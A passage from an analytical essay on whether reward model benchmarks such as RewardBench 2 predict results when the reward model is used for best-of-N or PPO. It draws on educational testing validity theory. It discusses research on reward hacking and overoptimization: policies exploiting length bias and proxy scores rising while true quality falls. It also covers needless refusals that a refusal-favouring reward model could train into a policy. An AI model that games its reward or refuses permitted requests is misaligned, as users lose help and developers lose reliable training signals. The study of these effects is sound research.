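The reward model misranks two random responses when the difference in noise runs against the difference in quality and is larger. Both differences are normally distributed, with standard deviations of √2*σ* and √2*σ*ᵣ. The paper leaves the resulting probability as an integral, which simplifies to

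$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

When a policy favours high-scoring responses, some of them score high because they are good and others because the noise happened to help. If a response scores *c*, its expected true quality is *c* multiplied by

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This is the same effect that makes the top students on one exam do a little less well on the next. When quality and noise vary equally, accuracy is 75% and *d* is 0.5, so only half of an apparent gain is real. At 60% accuracy, about a tenth of the gain is real, and at 90%, about nine tenths. (These figures apply to pairs drawn at random from the policy's own responses, so nobody can get the Skywork model's *d* by putting its 84.1 into the formula.)

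In this model, two reward models with equal accuracy would lose the same share of the gain, and a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. The best-of-N results didn't fit that pattern. As selection grew stronger, true quality hardly fell with one golden model but dropped under nearly every proxy with another, even when the accuracies were similar.

Real reward models often make systematic errors rather than independent ones. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers does so every time, and optimization then favors long answers. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but the loss in quality also depends on whether a policy can learn to trigger the same errors repeatedly.

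### Training nine models and asking people to vote

In PPE's training experiment, people judged nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of which Frick and colleagues had trained using a different popular reward model. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The starting model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response that each reward model ranked highest became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. Everything else was the same for all nine copies.

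The trained models were then tested on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Training with the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised the Arena score from 1178 to 1216. On the usual Arena scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. The models trained with four of the nine reward models scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the model before this training. Those four reward models included Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

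Of the metrics calculated from PPE's human votes, plain accuracy predicted these scores best. Metrics of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no predictive value. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual pairs of responses, because its mistakes average out, but DPO trains on the individual pairs. Results on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these scores.

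Frick and colleagues put prompt categories on a common scale and compared each reward model's average score across categories with its scores in its weaker ones. Scores in the weaker categories predicted the Arena scores better, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80 for accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training.

The headline correlation between PPE and the Arena scores is 0.77, but it comes from only nine reward models, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also tried many combinations of metric and domain on the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlation is probably inflated. DPO is also a mild test of a reward model, because the nine models only scored responses from the untrained policy. That makes the experiment closer to best-of-16 selection than to PPO,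 and Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may have different requirements.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

The best evidence for any of these benchmarks concerns RewardBench 2 and best-of-N. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that had not yet had preference training, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests covering mathematics, coding, factual recall, exact instructions, general reasoning and open-ended requests. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The selected responses' average results on the seven tests correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87, so the benchmark score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in results.

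The Factuality domain had the highest correlation with the overall results. Math scores predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, and Malik and colleagues say this is because the seven tests don't directly require those skills.

The team deliberately chose a weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They also tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and dropped them. So many of these models' 16 responses were correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward model, and results on the different tests stopped correlating with one another. Dropping them made sense for an experiment, but developers often have a strong policy. A better reward model won't help much if nearly all of that policy's candidates are already right. On harder tasks, the reward model has to catch subtler mistakes than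 Tulu's, and the 0.87 is little evidence of whether it can.

The correlation is also higher than it would be among good reward models alone, because the models tested vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues published individual scores for 17 reward models they trained, and the correlation between these scores and best-of-N results is 0.91. It falls to 0.65 without the three models they trained on reversed preferences.

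### RewardBench 2 and PPO

Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models in PPO training, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They measured the trained policies on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on these tests. For comparison, a version of Tulu trained with DPO averages 60.3.

Nine reward models matched to the policy scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them performed about equally well, with average scores between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. The benchmark scores could be used to identify reward models trained on reversed preferences, but not to rank the decent ones.

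Results were worse when the reward model and policy were mismatched. Three reward models had a different lineage from the policy because they started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Two had the same lineage as the policy, but their training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. The table shows each group's average scores, including those on the other benchmarks.

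| | Matched (9) | Different lineage (3) | Different prompts (2) | Reversed labels (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 60.6 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 23.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 48.0 |
| RM-Bench | 67.3 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| PPE, preference | 62.1 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 49.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.1 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 48.9 |
| Result with best-of-16 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 36.8 |
| Result after PPO | 60.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 49.5 |

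The reward models from a different lineage had the highest average on all five benchmarks and were also the best at best-of-16 selection. After PPO, however, the policies trained with them scored 4.5 points below those of the matched group. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, raised its policy's score by only 0.4 points. None of the benchmarks in the table predicted this. RewardBench 2 scores correlate with PPO results at 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but at −0.72 when the three trained on reversed labels are excluded.

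The results for the reward models with different prompts are easier to explain. These models score higher than the matched group on both RewardBench versions but slightly lower on RM-Bench and PPE, and they also did slightly worse at best-of-16.

It isn't clear why lineage should matter so much. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so their lineages separated only after pretraining. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own base model, which could distort training, but they did not test whether this caused the drop. They repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. However, all three mismatched reward models started from the same model and trained the same policy. A natural next experiment would be to train a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward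 model. If the Tulu-based ones did worse there, lineage would be the likely explanation, but if the Llama-based ones did worse again, the problem would be those reward models themselves.

Frick and colleagues' results suggest that, under DPO, a reward model can improve a policy without sharing its lineage, and that a shared lineage doesn't guarantee improvement. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which belongs to a different model family, raised their Llama policy's score by 26 points. An earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B didn't raise it.

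The plateau could also come partly from the method. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, or saved stage of training, for each reward model across a range of settings. That hides differences in how quickly policies improved and whether they got worse later.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Speed is the subject of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* PPO and similar algorithms make responses more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it, by an amount that depends on the gap. If all the responses a policy usually writes get nearly the same score, every adjustment is tiny, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by the reward variance:

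$$\mathrm{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where *y* and *y′* are two responses that the policy writes independently to the same prompt. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, that limit becomes ten times as long. The limit holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score.

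They prove a stronger result for a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one works because it scores one good response far above everything else, so training soon shifts the policy toward that response, and the order of the other responses has little effect.

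The triangle item from RewardBench 2 is a small example of the effect. Suppose a policy writes each of the four responses a quarter of the time, and a second reward model scores each response at exactly one tenth of the first model's score.

| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 1.31 |
| Second reward model | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.013 |
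| Either one, divided by its standard deviation | 1.75 | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.96 | 1.00 |

Both reward models get the item right and pick the same response in best-of-4. But the correct response scores 1.725 above the average under the first and only 0.1725 above it under the second. With the same training settings, the early push towards the correct response is a tenth as strong under the second. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy would also be ten times as large relative to the second model's compressed scores, so the policy would end up closer to where it started.

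The last row shows that normalization removes this problem. Once a developer divides each model's scores by their standard deviation, the two reward models are identical. The argument therefore does not apply to a reward model whose scores are only smaller by a constant factor.

Normalization helps less when the compression is uneven. Suppose the second reward model gives these four responses nearly equal scores but scores gibberish far lower. If the developer calculates the standard deviation from a broad sample that includes gibberish, it will be large, and dividing by it will leave the four scores close together. The policy almost never writes gibberish, so it gets little guidance. Some algorithms avoid this by normalizing within each prompt's set of responses. This restores small differences to full size, but it also enlarges meaningless ones, such as those between four equally good answers.

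In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, Razin and colleagues found that a perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. They used an existing reward model as the standard of true quality and built the perfectly accurate model by squeezing that standard's scores together without changing their order. After they normalized all the reward models, the perfectly accurate one had a variance of 0.111, while five ordinary ones had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

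Across these six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly because of the artificial model, which has perfect accuracy by construction. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Variance alone can also mislead. When the team tried four public reward models on several policies, the least accurate one on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in reward score, but true quality did not rise to match.

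The best of the four public reward models depended on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's typical responses well and another's hardly at all, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. These results concern progress within a limited training budget. With longer training, inaccurate reward models stopped improving the policy sooner and sometimes made it worse. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is the best choice, whatever its variance.

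### A test with personal preferences

Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of check on Personalized RewardBench in 2026. They used six scalar reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model then judged whether each response covered the points the person asking would want. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
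|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model that the benchmark ranks first also performed best in both best-of-N and PPO. But the model it ranks last, with a score barely above guessing, came second in both. The rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

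These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' description of accuracy as a "faithful predictor". Their paper puts more weight on NDCG, a measure that rewards getting the top of a list right, and the benchmark scores 0.92 and 0.93 on it. But in a list of six, ranking the best model first is enough to get two thirds of the maximum NDCG. The paper also reports narrow error margins for each model's accuracy. More items would narrow those margins further, but only testing more reward models could show whether accuracy predicts results in use generally. The benchmark did beat two older personalized benchmarks, whose rank correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

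The Skywork model that scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 came fifth out of six in best-of-16 and fourth after PPO. Its PPO average conceals large changes in opposite directions. The policy's score rose from 0.148 to 0.361 in lifestyle but fell from 0.123 to 0.043 in arts and from 0.138 to 0.022 in society. Ma and colleagues trained with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which may have let such a small model drift far enough to hurt its performance. A developer using normal safeguards might not see such changes. But under the same conditions, two InternLM2 models, which also come from a different family than the policy, more than doubled its score.

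### Calibration and worst cases

Some researchers propose reporting more than accuracy because benchmark scores and training results can differ. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward model researchers have neglected lessons from the older study of evaluation metrics, such as those for machine translation. One lesson is to check calibration, which is how well the size of a score difference matches how often the higher-scored response is better. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 1.5 implies an 82% chance that the higher-scored response is better. If the reward model is right on only 65% of such pairs, it is overconfident. RewardBench 2 mostly checks which response scores highest, so an overconfident reward model can do well on it and then exaggerate differences in reward during training.

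The argument is plausible, but the available evidence that calibration predicts results is weak. Wen and colleagues used a standard measure of calibration error, and its rank correlation with results was only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same items. Their reward models all had the same design and differed only in label noise, so calibration might matter more among models built in different ways.

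A well-calibrated reward model can still give scores with too little variance for a policy to learn quickly. If the policy's responses are about equally good, the model will give them similar scores.

Gehrmann also recommends leaderboards that show models' shortcomings instead of hiding them in an average, citing Frick and colleagues' result on weak categories. RewardBench 2 could easily make this change by ranking reward models on their lowest domain score. The Skywork model would still lead Malik and colleagues' table of top models, with a lowest score of 66.3, in precise instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rise from fifth to second, and LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b would fall from second to joint fourth.

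However, precise instruction following is the lowest-scoring domain for all of these models, so a ranking by minimum score would mostly rank them on that one skill, based on 160 items. Frick and colleagues avoided this by putting categories on a common scale before comparing them. A weak domain also matters only if the policy's training will include such prompts.

### Whether a predictive score needs a theory

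Some would say that none of this requires an account of what the benchmark measures. Frick and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, in principle, "only the downstream LLM performance matters". If a score predicts which reward model will produce the best policy, a developer can use the score without knowing whether it reflects aligned judgment, a sense of style or something nobody has named. Insurers set premiums using correlations they can't fully explain, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

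The experiments give this view some support, because reasonable theories have predicted their results poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using test responses from the policy itself, and almost no predictive value in calibration, although both had seemed obviously relevant. A developer choosing a selector for best-of-N, with a policy and tasks like those Malik and colleagues used, can reasonably rely on the correlation of 0.87 without having a theory to explain it.

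A correlation between benchmark scores and results in use may not hold when conditions change, and the correlation alone does not indicate which changes matter. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a developer who knew only the correlation among matched reward models, or only the correlation with best-of-N results, would have had no reason to expect problems from a reward model with a different lineage. An explanation of why reward models succeed or fail can help identify the changes that matter. Razin and colleagues' theory, for example, implies that a reward model may work for one policy and fail for another, and it identifies a quantity that a developer can estimate by scoring a few hundred responses before training begins. New policies and training methods appear far more often than anyone repeats these experiments, so developers nearly always rely on a correlation from conditions that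 differ from their own.

Judging a benchmark by what it predicts also requires someone to decide which outcomes are worth having. Malik and colleagues measured outcomes with automated tests, Frick and colleagues with votes, Ma and colleagues with a language model's verdicts, and the other two teams with another reward model. A benchmark could predict votes perfectly because it rewards the confident mistakes that voters tend to favor. A developer who objects to such a benchmark has to say what the votes were supposed to measure, a question that judging benchmarks purely by prediction was meant to avoid.

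## What happens when the score guides decisions

A developer who knows how well a benchmark score predicts results still has to decide whether to act on the score. This step is Kane's decision inference, and the evidence for it has to include what happens afterwards to the policy, the benchmark and users.

### Whether consequences are part of validity

Testing experts agree that someone should study the consequences of using a test, but they disagree about whether that work belongs to validation. Messick counted the social consequences of score use as part of validity. Kane includes them because his approach evaluates decision rules, which have to be judged by their results. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"*, writes that consequences "loom large" in Kane's approach.

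W. James Popham, an American testing expert, argued in 1997 that consequences matter but that calling them validity confuses two questions. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek completely separates the question of what scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. One of Cizek's examples is a man with a raised PSA level, a possible sign of prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from whether treatment would do more good than harm. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single overall judgment of meaning and use that Messick called for.

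*Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) defends the broader view with court cases. In 1972, a California court stopped schools from using IQ tests to place Black students in classes for children considered intellectually disabled. Shepard writes that the tests might have been valid measures of intelligence in some other context, but were not valid for deciding whether a child could benefit from a regular class. Evidence about intelligence alone could not support the school district's claim about who would benefit.

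The two views require much the same evidence for a reward model benchmark but differ on who must provide it. On Messick's and Kane's view, designers who recommend using a score to choose a reward model for RLHF need evidence about the resulting policies, including any harm to users. On Cizek's view, the designers only have to establish what the score means. Whoever wants to use the score must then justify that use, with methods such as cost-benefit analysis.

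The second job in Cizek's division of labour may not get done. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, warn that treating accountability as a separate second stage can confine measurement experts to the first. A benchmark designer could likewise stop at accuracy while developers assume that accuracy is enough to justify using the score to make decisions.

### Overoptimization

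Training a policy on a reward model's scores can make those scores less trustworthy. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, overoptimization means raising a reward model's score past the point where true quality stops improving or starts to fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and used them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold reward changed.

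They measured optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. Gao and colleagues used its square root, *d*. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

The gold reward *R* followed a different curve for each method:

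$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both curves, *α* reflects the early gains and *β* reflects how quickly they erode. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The table shows this curve for two proxies with invented coefficients, both with *α* = 1. The gold reward is measured in standard deviations above the starting policy.

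| N | Distance *d* | Gold reward, *β* = 0.2 | Gold reward, *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The two proxies differ only modestly at N = 4, the number of responses in a RewardBench 2 item. At N = 1,400, one is at its peak and the other is no better than picking a response at random. Few developers sample that many responses, so they usually stop well before the damage becomes severe.

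Gao and colleagues chose the form of the real best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of *β*, so they withstood more optimization.

In best-of-N, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, but in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. Divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed more of it to achieve the same improvement, but when the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-N.

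Random noise of the kind Wen and colleagues modelled can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so when extra length no longer helps.

Their experiment used the gold model in place of people, so the results don't cover cases in which people's labels fail to match what they want. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and human judgment may differ from a reward model in ways that another reward model doesn't.

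One remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the fitted curve implies an extra gold reward of *βd* ln *k*. With *β* = 0.2, *d* = 5 and four stages, the gain is about 1.4 standard deviations. The formula assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

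Repeatedly retraining a whole reward model takes a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called R2M that needs less, because it updates only a small part of the reward model after every training step. The reward model uses the policy's internal activity as input, as well as its responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, R2M raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0%. The gain was 2.9% to 6.1% after adjustment for length, so longer answers may account for part of the improvement.

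R2M updates the reward model during training without new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the response the reward model scores highest as the better one and the lowest-scoring response as the worse one. This can help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it could also reinforce an existing mistaken preference. Updating also creates a problem for benchmarks, because a score obtained before training describes the original reward model, which has changed by the end of training.

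### Score inflation in schools

Schools have been working towards scores for much longer. American states test nearly all students in certain grades, and the results can affect schools and sometimes teachers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests only a sample of students and has lower stakes, so schools have less reason to prepare for it. If students are learning more, scores should rise on both the state tests and NAEP.

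*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared reading and mathematics trends on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the change across the pandemic. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. At that rate, the gap would grow by 0.25 standard deviations over ten years, enough to make a student at the 50th percentile appear to be at the 60th. Two earlier studies had found that the gap grew by 0.08 standard deviations every two years.

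Teaching to the test is one explanation. In Education Week (2008), testing researcher Daniel Koretz compared a test to a political poll, since both use a small sample to represent something larger. When the stakes are high, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and neglect the rest, so scores rise faster than learning. But reardon and colleagues also list cheating, selective testing of students and real differences in what the tests cover, so the 0.05 does not measure inflation alone.

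Ho and Polikoff draw on Koretz's work to argue that validity evidence from low-stakes testing can't support high-stakes use. Benchmark accuracy is low-stakes evidence in this sense, because the language models that wrote RewardBench 2's responses were not trained to get high scores from the reward model being tested, whereas a policy in RLHF is trained to get high scores from its reward model.

The comparison with school testing probably understates the risk of training a policy on a reward model's scores. A teacher sees test results once a year and may care about the neglected material anyway, whereas a policy is scored on each response it writes in training and gets no reward for preserving qualities that the reward model does not measure. Students can also learn even when their scores are inflated, but Gao and colleagues' policies eventually got worse as their proxy scores rose.

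Developers can borrow the idea of a second test by having people check samples of the policy's responses throughout training and never using those judgments as a reward. Another reward model would be a weaker check if it were trained on the same preference data, since the two might make the same mistakes.

### What leaderboards do to a benchmark

Developers also optimize reward models against benchmarks when they keep the training data and settings that produce the best scores. In the original RewardBench, for instance, boxed mathematics answers were always the correct ones. A developer comparing two datasets on that benchmark could have kept the one that taught a preference for boxed answers, believing that it taught better mathematical judgment.

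Malik and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they compared models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed less closely for outside developers' models than for models the team had trained. They call this potential "metric capture" of the first version. Their own models are a useful contrast because the team had tuned them for results in use or for open-ended exploration and had not adjusted RewardBench 2 to suit them.

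Other explanations are possible. The outside models vary more in design, and many of the best scored close together near the top of the old benchmark, which weakens a correlation even without tuning. Still, the current Skywork model matches the incorrect labels on mislabelled items unusually often, which raises the suspicion of tuning on newer benchmarks too.

The same could happen to RewardBench 2, especially if developers use it to choose training methods. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top model's training recipe to one's own system instead of using the finished model. They report, for example, that Skywork's preference data helped most with Focus and Safety, and that two passes through the training data sometimes worked better than the usual one. This advice helps with the lineage problem, but it could also lead developers to select data by benchmark score, which does not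 reflect whether the data matches their PPO prompts. In the team's own runs, policies did significantly worse when the prompts came from the Tulu collection but the reward model had been trained only on Skywork data.

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that AI leaderboards direct research effort by rewarding the winners with prestige, citations and trust. They cite Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who admitted that the company had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. That case concerned language models, but a developer could do the same with reward models.

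### Effects on users

When thousands of people label responses, some of their individual biases cancel out, but a single reward model applies the same biases to every response it scores, including any values inherited from its base model. In best-of-N, the reward model only selects among responses the policy already generates, and removing it ends its influence. RLHF trains the reward model's biases into the policy, so they remain after the reward model is removed and affect everyone who uses the policy.

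RewardBench 2's Safety domain does not penalize a reward model for always favouring refusals. A policy trained with such a model might refuse to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and user complaints could reveal the fault.

Cizek accepts that the consequences of using a score occasionally provide evidence about what it means. In one experiment, men and women packed golf balls while standing very close to an assembly line. The men did worse because their longer arms had too little room, which showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length. Needless refusals would similarly show that the Safety score partly measures a preference for refusing.

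The two sides would still disagree about harm that doesn't come from a measurement flaw. Suppose a reward model correctly applies a company's rule against explaining how to build a tattoo gun, and some users then get hurt following worse instructions they found elsewhere. Messick would consider that harm when evaluating validity, while Cizek would consider it only when deciding whether to use the score.

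Unrepresentative benchmarks could also disadvantage some groups. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which several had too many questions about men and Western places, and they argue that such benchmarks reward biased answers. They discuss AI benchmarks in general and do not trace a particular reward model's bias through training to its users.

### One score, two decisions

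A developer can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a reward model is good enough for a given use, *B* the benefit of adopting a good one and *L* the loss from adopting a bad one, both compared with keeping the current system. There are two possible errors. Rejecting a good reward model forgoes *B*, and adopting a bad one costs *L*. Adoption is worthwhile on average if

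$$pB - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

The table applies the rule to best-of-16 selection and PPO training. All the numbers are invented, but the probabilities follow the general pattern in Malik and colleagues' results. Higher scores were associated with better selection, but among decent reward models they hardly predicted how well training would go.

| | Best-of-16 | PPO training |
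|---|---|---|
| Benefit of adopting a good reward model (*B*) | 2 | 3 |
| Loss from adopting a bad one (*L*) | 3 | 9 |
| Probability needed | 60% | 75% |
| Probability it is good, if it scores 65 | 50% | 55% |
| Probability it is good, if it scores 75 | 75% | 58% |
| Probability it is good, if it scores 84 | 90% | 60% |
| Average gain from adopting at a score of 84 | 1.5 | −1.8 |

The developer could set a cut-off at a score of about 69 for best-of-16, but even a score of 84 isn't enough for training. A reward model with the same 70% chance of being good for either use would qualify for best-of-16 but not for training, because the loss from a bad reward model is larger in training. It can waste the whole run and leave its faults in the policy.

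A small trial run might make the training plan worthwhile. Suppose a trial reduces the payoff by 0.5, and 90% of good reward models pass it but only 20% of bad ones do. If a reward model has a 60% chance of being good before the trial, passing raises that to 87%, which is above the 75% needed. Running the trial and adopting the model only if it passes gains 0.4 on average, after subtracting the 0.5 for the trial. If the policy has a different lineage and the starting probability is only 40%, the same plan loses 0.5 on average, and the developer should look for another reward model.

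The result also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If users bear 6 of the 9 units lost in a bad training run, a developer who ignores those losses will set *L* at 3 and need a probability of only 50%. The reward model that scored 84 would then qualify for training without a trial.

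## A validity argument for one reward model

Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link", so strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. If a developer wants to use the Skywork model in RLHF, the weak inference is the one from the model's RewardBench 2 score to the trained policy. Adding another thousand items to the benchmark would make the score more precise but would not strengthen that inference.

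Kane's rule takes for granted that the inferences form a chain. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that evidence about AI often doesn't form one, because separate teams produce it for their own purposes and someone else puts it together later. Reynolds writes the problem as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

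*C*₁ and *C*₂ are inferences, and *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ is the combined inference, *C*₁ followed by *C*₂. Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for the intended use. Even when the evidence is good enough for each inference separately, it may not be good enough for the combination.

Reynolds gives a real example from law. Companies advertised AI research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieve text from trusted legal databases. The databases may well have been reliable, but the companies offered no evidence that this made the answers reliable. When Magesh and colleagues tested tools from two major vendors, both vendors' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

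### Studies that never meet

To find such gaps, Reynolds recommends recording five things about each study: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two studies can be linked in an argument only if the end point of the first matches the starting point of the second in all five, or if separate evidence bridges the difference. The table compares the Skywork model's score with a study of RLHF and with an imaginary developer's plan.

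| | Skywork model's score | PPO runs by Malik and colleagues | Developer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The Skywork model alone | 17 other reward models, each used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT | The Skywork model, used to train the developer's own policy |
| Population | 1,865 prompts with fixed responses | Tulu training prompts, then nine tests | Questions from customers |
| Conditions | Usually four candidates, one wording | PPO with the team's settings | PPO with the developer's settings |
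| Outcome | Average of six domain scores | Policy's average on the nine tests | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Period | Model released in 2025 | Models available in 2025 | The next six months |

The developer needs this record because the Skywork model's score of 84.1 doesn't show that it will train a policy at least as well as the nine reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5. Those nine all trained good policies, but they shared a lineage with the policy, and the Skywork model may not share one with the developer's. Liu and colleagues built it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also the starting point for the three reward models whose policies barely improved in the PPO runs. That is a reason for caution with a Tulu policy, though it isn't evidence about the Skywork model itself.

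Readers can also confuse models with similar names. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B come from successive generations, and the older one scores about 12 points lower on RewardBench 2. Several of the most informative studies of Skywork models, including reWordBench and *reward-lens*, used older versions, as did *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*.

### Studies that meet without passing on support

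Two studies can match in all five respects and still give a wrong answer when combined. Suppose a company uses best-of-16 selection and then has staff review the chosen answers. In one study, reward models with higher benchmark scores leave fewer errors in those answers. In another, with the same reward models and prompts, reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The table gives an invented case.

| Per 1,000 answers | Lower-scoring reward model | Higher-scoring reward model |
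|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 80 |
| Errors left if reviewers catch 90% from each | 20 | 8 |
| Share that reviewers really catch | 98% | 70% |
| Errors really left | 4 | 24 |

Reviewers catch 90% of the errors overall (252 of 280). But the errors that get past the better reward model are subtler, so reviewers miss more of them, and the final answers contain six times as many errors as with the other model.

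If *B* is the benchmark score, *D* is whether the selected answer contains an error and *Z* is whether an error remains after review, the company needs

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{D} P(Z \mid D, B)\,P(D \mid B)$$

The review study provides only *P*(*Z* | *D*), an average over both reward models. This average can replace *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) if reviewers are equally good at catching both models' errors, which nobody checked. Similarly, in the PPO runs, what a given benchmark score implies about training depends on lineage.

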